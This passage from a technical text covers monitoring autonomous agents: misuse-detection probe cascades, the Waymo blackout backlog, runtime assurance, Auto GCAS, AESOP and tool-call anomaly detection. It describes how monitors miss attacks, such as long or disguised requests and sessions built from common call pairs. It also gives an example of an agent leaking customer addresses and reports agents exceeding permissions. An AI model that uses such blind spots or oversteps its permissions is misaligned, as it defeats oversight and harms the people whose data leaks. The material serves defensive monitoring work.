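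For each conversation passed to the second model, the cascade averaged that model's score with the probe's instead of using the second model's score alone. This improved on the probe even when the second model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that they made different mistakes. But no cascade beat the strongest monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model that read every conversation.

Their method of choosing uncertain cases would need to change in deployment. It selects the conversations with scores closest to the median. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the method would send the second model mostly conversations that were clearly ordinary.

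Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work has since informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini services. They compared the probes with language models that received instructions to classify the same requests, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models:

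| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
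| Missed attacks that a language model had disguised | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The first stage of a cascade can fail badly under distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained the averaging probe on short requests. It scores a request by averaging over all its tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so one harmful question among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the score. A cascade that passed on only the requests this probe flagged would miss at least 99% of such attacks, however good the second model was.

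The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so ordinary text elsewhere can't dilute the evidence. It was trained only on short requests. Training a probe on long requests also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

In the cascade, the probe settles the requests with very high or very low scores, and Flash decides the rest. The cascade did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, on a combined error measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues also report that sending Flash 8% of requests produced fewer errors than either the probe or a language model alone. If all requests were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two results probably describe different settings. The error bars are wide enough that most of the differences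 between settings could be due to chance. Researchers at Anthropic also tested probes as a first stage for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and many of their findings agree with those of McKenzie and colleagues.

The selected probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so at a million harmless requests a day it would send 7,000 of them to the second stage. A second model can review that many, but a small team of people could not.

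### When the second stage fills up

The average of 3 units per step in the first example assumes that the first check flags 2% of steps. When conditions change, a check for unfamiliar inputs might flag half of all steps, which would raise the average to 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 units. An agent with just enough computing power for quiet periods would then have to leave flagged steps unchecked or wait for the results. An attacker could also overload the second stage by sending many borderline inputs.

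Human operators become overloaded sooner than computers do. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 asks a remote operator for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The fleet sends 100 requests an hour, which keeps fewer than two operators busy on average. If conditions change and every vehicle asks once every ten minutes, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and needs 100 operators.

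Even in quiet periods, the company needs some spare capacity because requests bunch up by chance. If they arrive independently and the time to answer them varies randomly around one minute, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

| Operators on duty | Share of their time in use | Average wait before an operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| 3 | 56% | 13 seconds |
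| 4 | 42% | 3 seconds |

A third operator cuts the wait by 90%, but the formula assumes that requests are independent. A storm or a power failure affects many vehicles at the same time, so a company that tested its service only on ordinary days might wrongly conclude that it had plenty of staff.

Suppose the company has ten operators when the rate rises to one request per vehicle every ten minutes, and each vehicle stands still until it gets an answer. Ten minutes later, about 570 vehicles are waiting. The queue stops growing when 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are standing still, because the 100 still moving send only ten requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. Each vehicle then drives for ten minutes between waits of an hour and a half.

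No vehicle in this example has malfunctioned. Each one detected something uncertain and requested help, as its designers intended, but its own signals don't show how many others are doing the same. A vehicle that waits in a traffic lane adds to the disruption that caused its request, so what it does while waiting matters a great deal. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote to US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

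### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers blocked intersections.

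Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

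Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour also caused some.

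The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually, that one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo's representative had earlier told state regulators of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

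Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. At the same hearing, the head of the city's emergency department recalled that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's timeline, in which the first hours were quiet, unless she meant the evening.

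### Why 70 agents were not enough

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that any available agent with the right certification can answer a request from any car. Agents normally answer within seconds. A car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and in most cases it resolves its own question before an agent replies.

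A rough calculation suggests that the average number of requests does not explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings in 11 hours is about 11 a minute. If every crossing had produced a request that took a minute to answer, 11 agents could have kept up on average. The requests must therefore have come in bursts, taken unusually long to answer, or reached only some of the agents. If half of the crossings had fallen within one hour and each had produced a one-minute request, those requests would have occupied about 58 agents, who also had other cities to serve. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

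Poor handling of the queue could also have contributed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that other experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. In its accounts, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests. The cause matters for prevention because extra agents can't help a car that has lost its connection.

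### Reserve staff and smaller fleets

The most direct remedy is to keep more people available. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for mandatory backup staff. Full cover is expensive: the imaginary fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need 100 operators on duty at all times, although three are enough on an ordinary day.

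Calling in extra staff costs less but takes time. If 90 operators joined the original ten half an hour after the surge began, they would find about 855 vehicles stopped and need another 21 minutes to clear the queue. A reserve that serves several cities can respond sooner, as long as the cities don't have emergencies on the same day.

A company can also reduce the number of requests by taking vehicles off the road. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks the workload of its remote staff in real time. When they are too busy, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Waymo eventually suspended its service too, 55 minutes after the surge began. It said at the March hearing that it had let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations.

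Acting early requires monitoring the requests themselves. By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Such an alert can be fast and needs almost no computation. Suppose a fleet normally sends one of these requests per minute and a blackout raises the rate to five. If requests arrive independently, a CUSUM on the number per minute gains about 4 units of evidence each minute during the blackout. A threshold of 13.2 limits false alarms to one a year on average, and the surge would trigger the alert in three to four minutes. The alert saves time only if the company has already decided how to respond.

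### Sorting and combining requests

When requests exceed capacity, the order in which operators answer them affects the total harm. Suppose a car parked at the kerb asks for help first, with a problem that takes three minutes to solve, and a car blocking an ambulance also needs a confirmation that takes 30 seconds. Answering in order of arrival makes the ambulance wait an extra three minutes, while answering the blocking car first makes the parked car wait an extra 30 seconds.

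To sort requests this way, the system needs some information about urgency before anyone looks at them, such as the car's position on the road. It also has to consider the cars together. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a line would have achieved nothing until the car in front moved. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote agents to vehicles, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

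Unlike sorting, combining identical requests reduces their number. Suppose traffic lights are out at 200 intersections and 800 cars each reach one of them every five minutes. If each car asks every time, operators receive 160 requests a minute. If one answer instead applies to every car at that intersection for the next ten minutes, they receive at most 20 a minute, however many cars are in the fleet.

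Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, so its cars need fewer confirmations when they come to a dark traffic signal. This changes what the cars' monitoring treats as normal in that region, and a dark signal there is no longer a reason to ask for help.

A mistake in a shared answer reaches every car, whereas an operator who misjudges an intersection when handling separate requests affects only one. A rule that suits a region in general can also be wrong in particular places. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treated those as four-way stops could have driven against an officer's signals. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo later issued a recall partly because its cars had trouble at manually controlled intersections. A car that relies on a regional rule therefore still needs its own check for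 people directing traffic, and a way to get help quickly when it finds one.

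## Acting in time: fallbacks and runtime assurance

An alarm is useful only if the agent can still reach a safe state when it comes. The monitor has to detect the event, the agent has to choose a response, and the fallback has to take effect, all before the hazard arrives:

detection delay + decision time + fallback time < time until harm

For a car that stops for an obstacle, distance is easier to work with than time. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and 5 metres per second squared, that is 225/10, or 22.5 metres. Until the brakes engage, the car continues at full speed, so each second of monitor delay adds 15 metres. With a total delay of *τ* seconds, the car needs a distance of:

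*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the obstacle is 60 metres away when it comes into view, the car can wait up to (60 − 22.5)/15 = 2.5 seconds before braking and still stop in time. Even a slightly longer delay is dangerous, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. If the brakes engage half a second too late, the car has 15 metres left instead of the 22.5 it needs, and it hits the obstacle at 8.7 metres per second, more than half its original speed.

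A designer who can't make the monitor faster can make the car slower. These are the highest speeds at which the car can stop within 60 metres:

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 80 km/h |
| 1 second | 72 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 59 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 36 km/h |

The car has to keep to this speed on every trip, so a slow monitor reduces the car's speed even if it never raises an alarm. The calculation also has to use a delay that the monitor almost never exceeds, not an average like those given earlier for CUSUM.

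### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes how a system can safely use a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. His Simplex architecture pairs this untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. A switch gives control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers then need to verify only the trusted controller and the switch. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for such designs.

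The switch has to act before the last moment at which braking would still prevent a crash. Suppose a car approaches a parked truck at 15 metres per second, and the trusted controller only brakes. It needs 22.5 metres to stop the car. If the untrusted controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for the tenth of a second between two checks by the switch, the car gets 1.5 metres closer and reaches 15.3 metres per second. It then needs 23.4 metres to stop, so the switch must act when the truck is 24.9 metres away.

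If the switch checked only once a second, the car could travel 16.5 metres and reach 18 metres per second between checks. It would then need another 32.4 metres to stop, so the switch would have to act at 48.9 metres and would often interrupt a controller that was about to brake anyway.

### Reachable sets

The same reasoning works for any system if engineers can model its motion. The reachable set contains every state that the system could enter before the next check, whatever the untrusted controller does. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switch hands control to the fallback if any part of the reachable set lies outside the recoverable set.

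For the car, a state consists of a distance and a speed, and one formula describes the recoverable set. More complicated systems usually need numerical methods. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for the car has 10,000 points. A drone needs about 12 variables to describe its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points. Engineers use approximations instead, such as an ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable set. An approximation must never include an unrecoverable state, so it usually makes the switch act earlier than necessary. Engineers can also simulate the fallback from the current state before each step to check that it still works.

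These guarantees depend on knowing the state. If the car's perception system misses the truck, the switch has no distance to check and will not act. Simplex can protect an agent from bad commands, but not from missed objects on its own. An anomaly score can also trigger the switch, though the proof then covers only the events that the monitor detects in time.

Aviation has a standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended to aircraft systems more generally. It describes how a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can limit the behaviour of a "complex function", such as a neural network, that is hard to certify by the usual methods. This should make it easier to update the network, provided that the safety case doesn't depend on the network's behaviour. But the manufacturer still has to choose the limits and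 show that the recovery function works from every state in which it might take over.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, is a runtime assurance system whose untrusted controller is a human pilot. It protects F-16 pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

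The timing condition is the same as for the car, with height in place of distance. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. By a rough calculation, it loses about 210 metres of height pulling out once its wings are level, and another 125 metres for each second of delay.

Pulling up earlier would leave more margin, but it would also interrupt fighter pilots, who often fly close to the ground on purpose. The designers therefore ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing nuisance warnings ahead of recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots who find the system a nuisance might turn it off, and then it would prevent no crashes.

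One way to limit nuisance activations is to delay the manoeuvre until the last instant that can still prevent a crash, which is when Lockheed Martin says the system acts. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally pull up or turn away before then, so the system should rarely activate. Engineers also adjusted the trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres, altitude buffers and pilot interface after test flights in 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The final flight of an earlier test programme included very low flying over California's deserts and canyons. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a design team member who was aboard some of the test runs and reported "no nuisance activations".

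Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, the highest published total. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system. A "save" assumes that the pilot would not have recovered alone. The true total is probably higher by now, since Lockheed Martin's page still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a future event.

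The system is spreading slowly. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Older aircraft are harder to equip because the fallback must be able to take over the controls. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. Taiwan may not finish installing the system on them until 2028.

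Auto GCAS has advantages that most autonomous agents lack. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, the aircraft measures its own motion accurately, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A delivery drone that detects something unfamiliar on its landing pad, by contrast, first has to determine whether it matters.

### AESOP: time for a slower judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) describes a way to give an agent time for that judgement. The system, AESOP, combines a fast check for unusual scenes, a slow language model that decides whether the scene is dangerous, and a planner that keeps the fallbacks available while the language model works.

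The fast check uses an object detector to list what the camera sees, such as "a keyboard on the ground". A small language model turns this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor computes an anomaly score by comparing the embedding with those of nominal observations, for example by cosine similarity. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of nominal scores, the larger language model starts to reason about whether to continue or choose one of several recovery regions, such as an open field or a second landing pad. The drone must be able to remain safely in each region once it arrives.

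The planner assumes that the language model will answer within *K* time steps. At every step, it computes one path to the normal destination and one path to each available recovery region:

- All the paths share their first action, so the drone can make progress towards its destination without losing its last way out.
- The recovery paths also share their first *K* actions and separate only afterwards.
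- After an alarm, the drone replans at each step with the remaining waiting time. It takes no action that would put any of the recovery regions offered to the language model out of reach.

Suppose the drone is flying at 5 metres per second with one landing site ahead of it and another behind. If it flies on for 1.5 seconds while the language model runs, it will be 7.5 metres further from the site behind and still moving away. To keep both sites within reach, it has to slow down. AESOP has no rule for slowing down; the drone slows because the recovery paths must share their first actions.

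Sinha and colleagues prove that if a fallback is reachable at the start, at least one will always be reachable. They also prove that the drone will enter the region the language model chooses within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm, where *T* is the length of the planned paths. Both results assume that the language model answers on time and that the drone moves exactly as its motion model predicts, so they don't account for gusts of wind. The proof bounds the time the drone takes to reach safety, which is the left side of the timing condition, but it can't show that the hazard will take longer.

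### What the AESOP experiments found

In 500 simulated scenarios, Sinha and colleagues gave the language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer and planned four seconds ahead. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen region every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but didn't account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. Most of the benefit therefore came from planning for the delay. Success here meant only that the drone reached the region the language model chose, whether or not that choice was right.

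They tested the language models' judgement separately, on written descriptions of unusual scenes for a simulated air taxi. The response times come from tests with a real drone that queried the models over a network:

| Model, reasoning step by step | Dangerous scenes in which it chose a fallback | Harmless scenes in which it chose a fallback | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 seconds |
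| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 seconds |

Both averages exceed the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. To cover most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, *K* would have to be nearly six seconds (the average plus three standard deviations), longer than the whole four-second plan. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones are more capable, but the planner must still allow for the slowest expected answer. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the agent should do if the answer comes too late.

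The reported speed on the real drone is 20 checks a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small onboard computer. The measured times, 25 milliseconds for the object detector and 28 for the embedding, give 18.8 checks a second, and the whole loop ran about 10 times a second. The drone landed normally among familiar clutter. It diverted to a second pad when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding area when both were occupied. The fast check flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, but the language model correctly cleared the drone to land.

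The drone used the smallest embedding model, which was less accurate than a larger one. In simulated driving scenes based on real failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, it caught 69% of anomalies with false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. Mistral, a model about 64 times larger, caught 95% at the same false-alarm rate but took 0.32 seconds per embedding. Even these results assumed perfect object detection.

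CLIP, an image model that needs no object detector, caught 86% of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. The false-alarm rate rose to 57% when CLIP's reference data contained only routes on which no anomaly appeared, because it also reacted to harmless differences in the scenery. A robot that enters a new district could have the same problem.

### Reducing the wait

Later work can shorten both stages. The probes for robot arms described earlier take less than a millisecond, compared with about 53 milliseconds for AESOP's fast check. However, they predict whether a manipulation task will fail, so they can't simply replace a check for unusual scenes.

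FORTRESS, a 2025 system from some of the researchers behind AESOP, does much of the slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal operation, large models identify possible places to retreat to and dangers to avoid. When an alarm comes, the robot can plan with this information instead of waiting for the models to respond.

Preparing information in advance makes the response faster, but it uses more computation in quiet periods and the information can become outdated. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and a slow model takes 20 seconds to assess a scene, the drone will be 200 metres past that scene when the assessment is ready. Preparation therefore works better for slow robots in stable surroundings than for fast robots in traffic.

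### When the fallback itself is out of its depth

A distribution shift can affect a fallback too. Suppose the car approaching the truck is on a wet road and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It now needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If the switch still acts at 24.9 metres because the recoverable set was calculated for a dry road, the car hits the truck at 8.7 metres per second, even though every component worked as designed.

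If the designer recalculates the set for a wet road, the switch has to act at 40.5 metres. Using that distance all year would cause needless braking on dry roads. Estimating the road's grip during the drive avoids this, but engineers then have to trust the estimate too.

A fallback should not depend on the component that failed. If a drone's camera may be unreliable, the drone should not need that camera to find an empty field to land in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that redundant components can still share software, communication, calibration or power. A simple fallback usually has fewer such dependencies, which is another reason to prefer braking or hovering to a second neural network.

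A fallback may also work for only a limited time. AESOP treats the holding area as a place where the drone can remain safely, but a drone with enough battery to hover for ten minutes has only that long to find somewhere to land. The designer should include battery charge in the state, so that the switch also acts while the drone still has enough energy to use a second fallback.

### When stopping is unsafe

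*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no fallback response, including stopping, is safe in every situation. A robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person can cause harm by stopping immediately. For example, cutting power to a two-legged robot's motors makes it fall over.

A stopped car can also be dangerous. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, because of what police described as a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage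 in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited local media reports that some people stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. No official source has confirmed this explanation. The article also reports several rear-end collisions.

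If the explanation is right, the cars met their own timing condition, but the drivers behind them then had to stop in time too. A driver who approaches at 20 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop. On a fast road, a bend or a truck ahead may hide a stationary car until the driver is closer than that.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but it requires more of the car to keep working. If it takes ten seconds to reach the edge of the road at an average of 10 metres per second, the car needs working perception, planning and steering for another 100 metres. A car that has lost only its connection can probably manage this, but one with a failed camera system may not, and stopping in its lane could then be the least dangerous option. The fallback should therefore depend on what has failed.

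Chinese regulators appear to be moving in this direction. According to 凤凰网科技, a mandatory national standard that reached its final draft in June 2026 requires a driverless car to control itself safely using its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement would also apply to cars that wait for a remote operator, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

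### What a needless switch costs

The more harm a fallback can do, the more likely the alarm should be to be real before the monitor triggers the fallback. Suppose a collision costs $1 million on average, and a fallback always prevents the predicted collision if the alarm is real. Stopping in a lane costs $20 in passenger delays and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, so it costs $1,020 on average. It is worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.1%.

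If the car can pull over instead, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, the average cost falls to $30, and pulling over is worthwhile at a probability of 0.003%. The safer fallback lets the monitor act on evidence about 34 times weaker, and so act sooner. Improving the fallback can therefore be a better investment than improving the detector.

A designer can also make the first response milder. AESOP first responds to an alarm by keeping its options open, which usually means slowing down. This causes little delay if alarms are rare, but at ten observations a second, a threshold at the 95th percentile would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. With an average wait of 3.1 seconds for each answer, the drone would spend about 60% of its normal flying time waiting for the language model, or somewhat less if false alarms came in clusters. A drone that must fly quickly needs a much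 stricter threshold or a rule that combines evidence over several frames.

### Returning to normal operation

The condition that triggers a fallback is a poor guide to when the agent should resume. In the earlier example, the car switches to braking 24.9 metres from the truck. After a tenth of a second of braking, it is 23.4 metres away and its speed has fallen to 14.5 metres per second. At that speed, it doesn't need to brake until it is just under 23.4 metres away, so the switch gives control back to the untrusted controller. If that controller accelerates again, the switch takes over at the next check, and the car could alternate between accelerating and braking several times a second.

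The usual remedy for rapid switching is to set separate limits for entering the fallback and for resuming normal operation. For example, the car might return control only after the distance has stayed at least 10 metres above the switching limit for three seconds. A wider gap between the limits reduces rapid switching but keeps the agent in its fallback longer.

AESOP resumes when the language model classifies an anomaly as harmless, but if the object is still in view, the fast check can flag it again at the next step. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the language model's answers to avoid flagging the same thing again. This would save time, but it risks reference contamination. GPT-4 classified 11% of the dangerous scenes in their test as harmless. If the monitor added those scenes to its reference, it would accept similar dangers in future without querying the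 language model.

An agent in a fallback may also be unable to tell whether the problem has gone. A drone with a worn actuator makes no errors in its motion predictions while it sits on the ground, so an hour without alarms is no evidence that it can fly. It has to test itself where failure would do little harm, such as by hovering a metre above the pad. A drone that landed because of fog, however, can use its camera to check whether the fog has cleared.

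Unlike responding to an alarm, resuming often has no deadline. An agent that has reached a safe place can run slow checks, ask a person or wait for better conditions, so it can require much stronger evidence to resume than to stop. A car blocking a middle lane does not have this time, so an unsafe fallback also makes it harder to resume carefully.

Baidu resumed service in Wuhan gradually. The Straits Times reported that residents saw its cars on the roads again from early July, some with safety drivers. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on August 3 that passengers could hail them in three districts. Starting with fewer roads and a person on board limits the harm if the fault returns. But Baidu had not explained the cause, so outsiders could not judge whether driving on those roads would expose the fault. If a lost connection did stop the cars, months of uneventful trips with a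 good connection would show very little about what they would do the next time the connection failed.

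## Monitoring software agents that use tools

Software agents, like physical ones, can do harm through a series of actions. Most are language models connected to tools, which are programs that search files, send email or make payments. The model writes a call, the tool returns text, and the model reads that text before writing the next call. A session is the series of calls and results produced by one task.

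A robot arm repeats a few tasks many times, so its designer can record its normal behaviour at each moment. A software agent may never get the same request twice, and it can handle one request in several ways. *TraceAegis* (2025) gives the example of a medical agent guiding a patient who has ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent may consult orthopaedics first or psychiatry first, and both orders are normal.

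Calls can also cause harm without returning an error. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, describe an agent that has to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot first and then fails to find another. The calls are in the wrong order, but each one returns a success code, so a monitor that looks for errors finds none.

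### Seven ordinary calls

Suppose the delivery company has an agent that handles refunds and plans routes. A customer asks for a refund of the delivery fee on order 4417, and the agent makes these calls:

| | Call | When the agent normally makes it | What is odd here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 4417 | At the start of most requests | Nothing |
| 2 | Read the refund policy | During refunds | Nothing |
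| 3 | Read order 4417 | To check the order against the policy | A repeat, but a common one |
| 4 | Export all addresses in the postcode | After reading an order, to plan a route | A refund doesn't need other customers' addresses |
| 5 | Read order 4417 | After an export, to plan a route | The third reading of the same order |
| 6 | Refund the fee | After reading an order | Nothing |
| 7 | Email a file | After a refund, to send a receipt | The agent planned to send a receipt, but the file is the address list |

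Suppose an agent's tool calls send a list of addresses outside the company. The company's rules permit each call, and each pair of consecutive calls is common in the agent's records, so a monitor can detect the leak only by examining the whole session.

A monitor can compute several scores from the log without understanding the text. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a chi-squared test on how often the agent calls each tool, a comparison of the values it passes to the tools, and the edit distance between sequences of calls. If a refund normally takes four calls (read the order, read the policy, refund, email), this session has an edit distance of three because it contains three extra calls. But a complicated, legitimate refund might also need three extra calls. The monitor can also add up the session's cost, count repeated calls, and record how many times agents pass work to other agents.

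Two other signals depend on meaning: the export departs from the customer's goal, and the attachment contradicts the agent's stated plan. Detecting either usually takes a second language model, which needs far more computation than counting calls and may still miss the problem. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to recognise abnormal sessions, which can include loops and redundant steps that look plausible individually.

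Checking whether an action serves the goal isn't enough either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used language models to judge 600 sessions in which agents had exceeded their permissions. The models classed 85.4% of the first violations as steps towards completing the task, with no evidence of a competing error. That share is approximate because models made the judgements, but a monitor that objected only to actions unrelated to the task would probably accept most of these violations.

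### Learning which call follows which

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each session to a sequence of symbols, with a different symbol for each kind of call or message, and count how often one symbol follows another. The result is a finite-state machine, a map of states and the moves between them, in which the current state is the last symbol. For twelve public datasets, the machines had only 7 to 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build.

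If symbol *a* has followed state *q* a total of *C* times, out of *N* moves from that state, and there are *K* symbols, the estimated probability of *a* is:

*p* = (*C* + 1) / (*N* + *K*)

The surprise of a move with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, and the average over a session gives an anomaly score. Suppose the refund agent has five kinds of call, and all 95 refunds on record were followed by an email. An email after the next refund has a probability of 96/100 and a surprise of 0.06 bits, while a second refund immediately after the first has a probability of 1/100 and a surprise of 6.6 bits.

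This score would catch the double refund but not the seven-call log, where every pair is common. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a session made up of usual pairs can pass. A longer memory is hard to use because the records contain fewer examples of each longer sequence. When the researchers based the surprise on the last two symbols instead of one, the average AUROC for predicting failure fell by about two percentage points.

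Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure from the surprise scores and from features of each state, such as how often the session visited it and how many errors occurred there. Its AUROC was 80% for SWE-agent, which repairs software, and 94% for customer-service agents on telecom problems. Whether a session contained moves missing from the map predicted failure no better than chance, because the map covers both failed and successful sessions and nearly every session fits it. When the researchers built separate maps for failed and successful SWE-agent sessions, the maps differed considerably.

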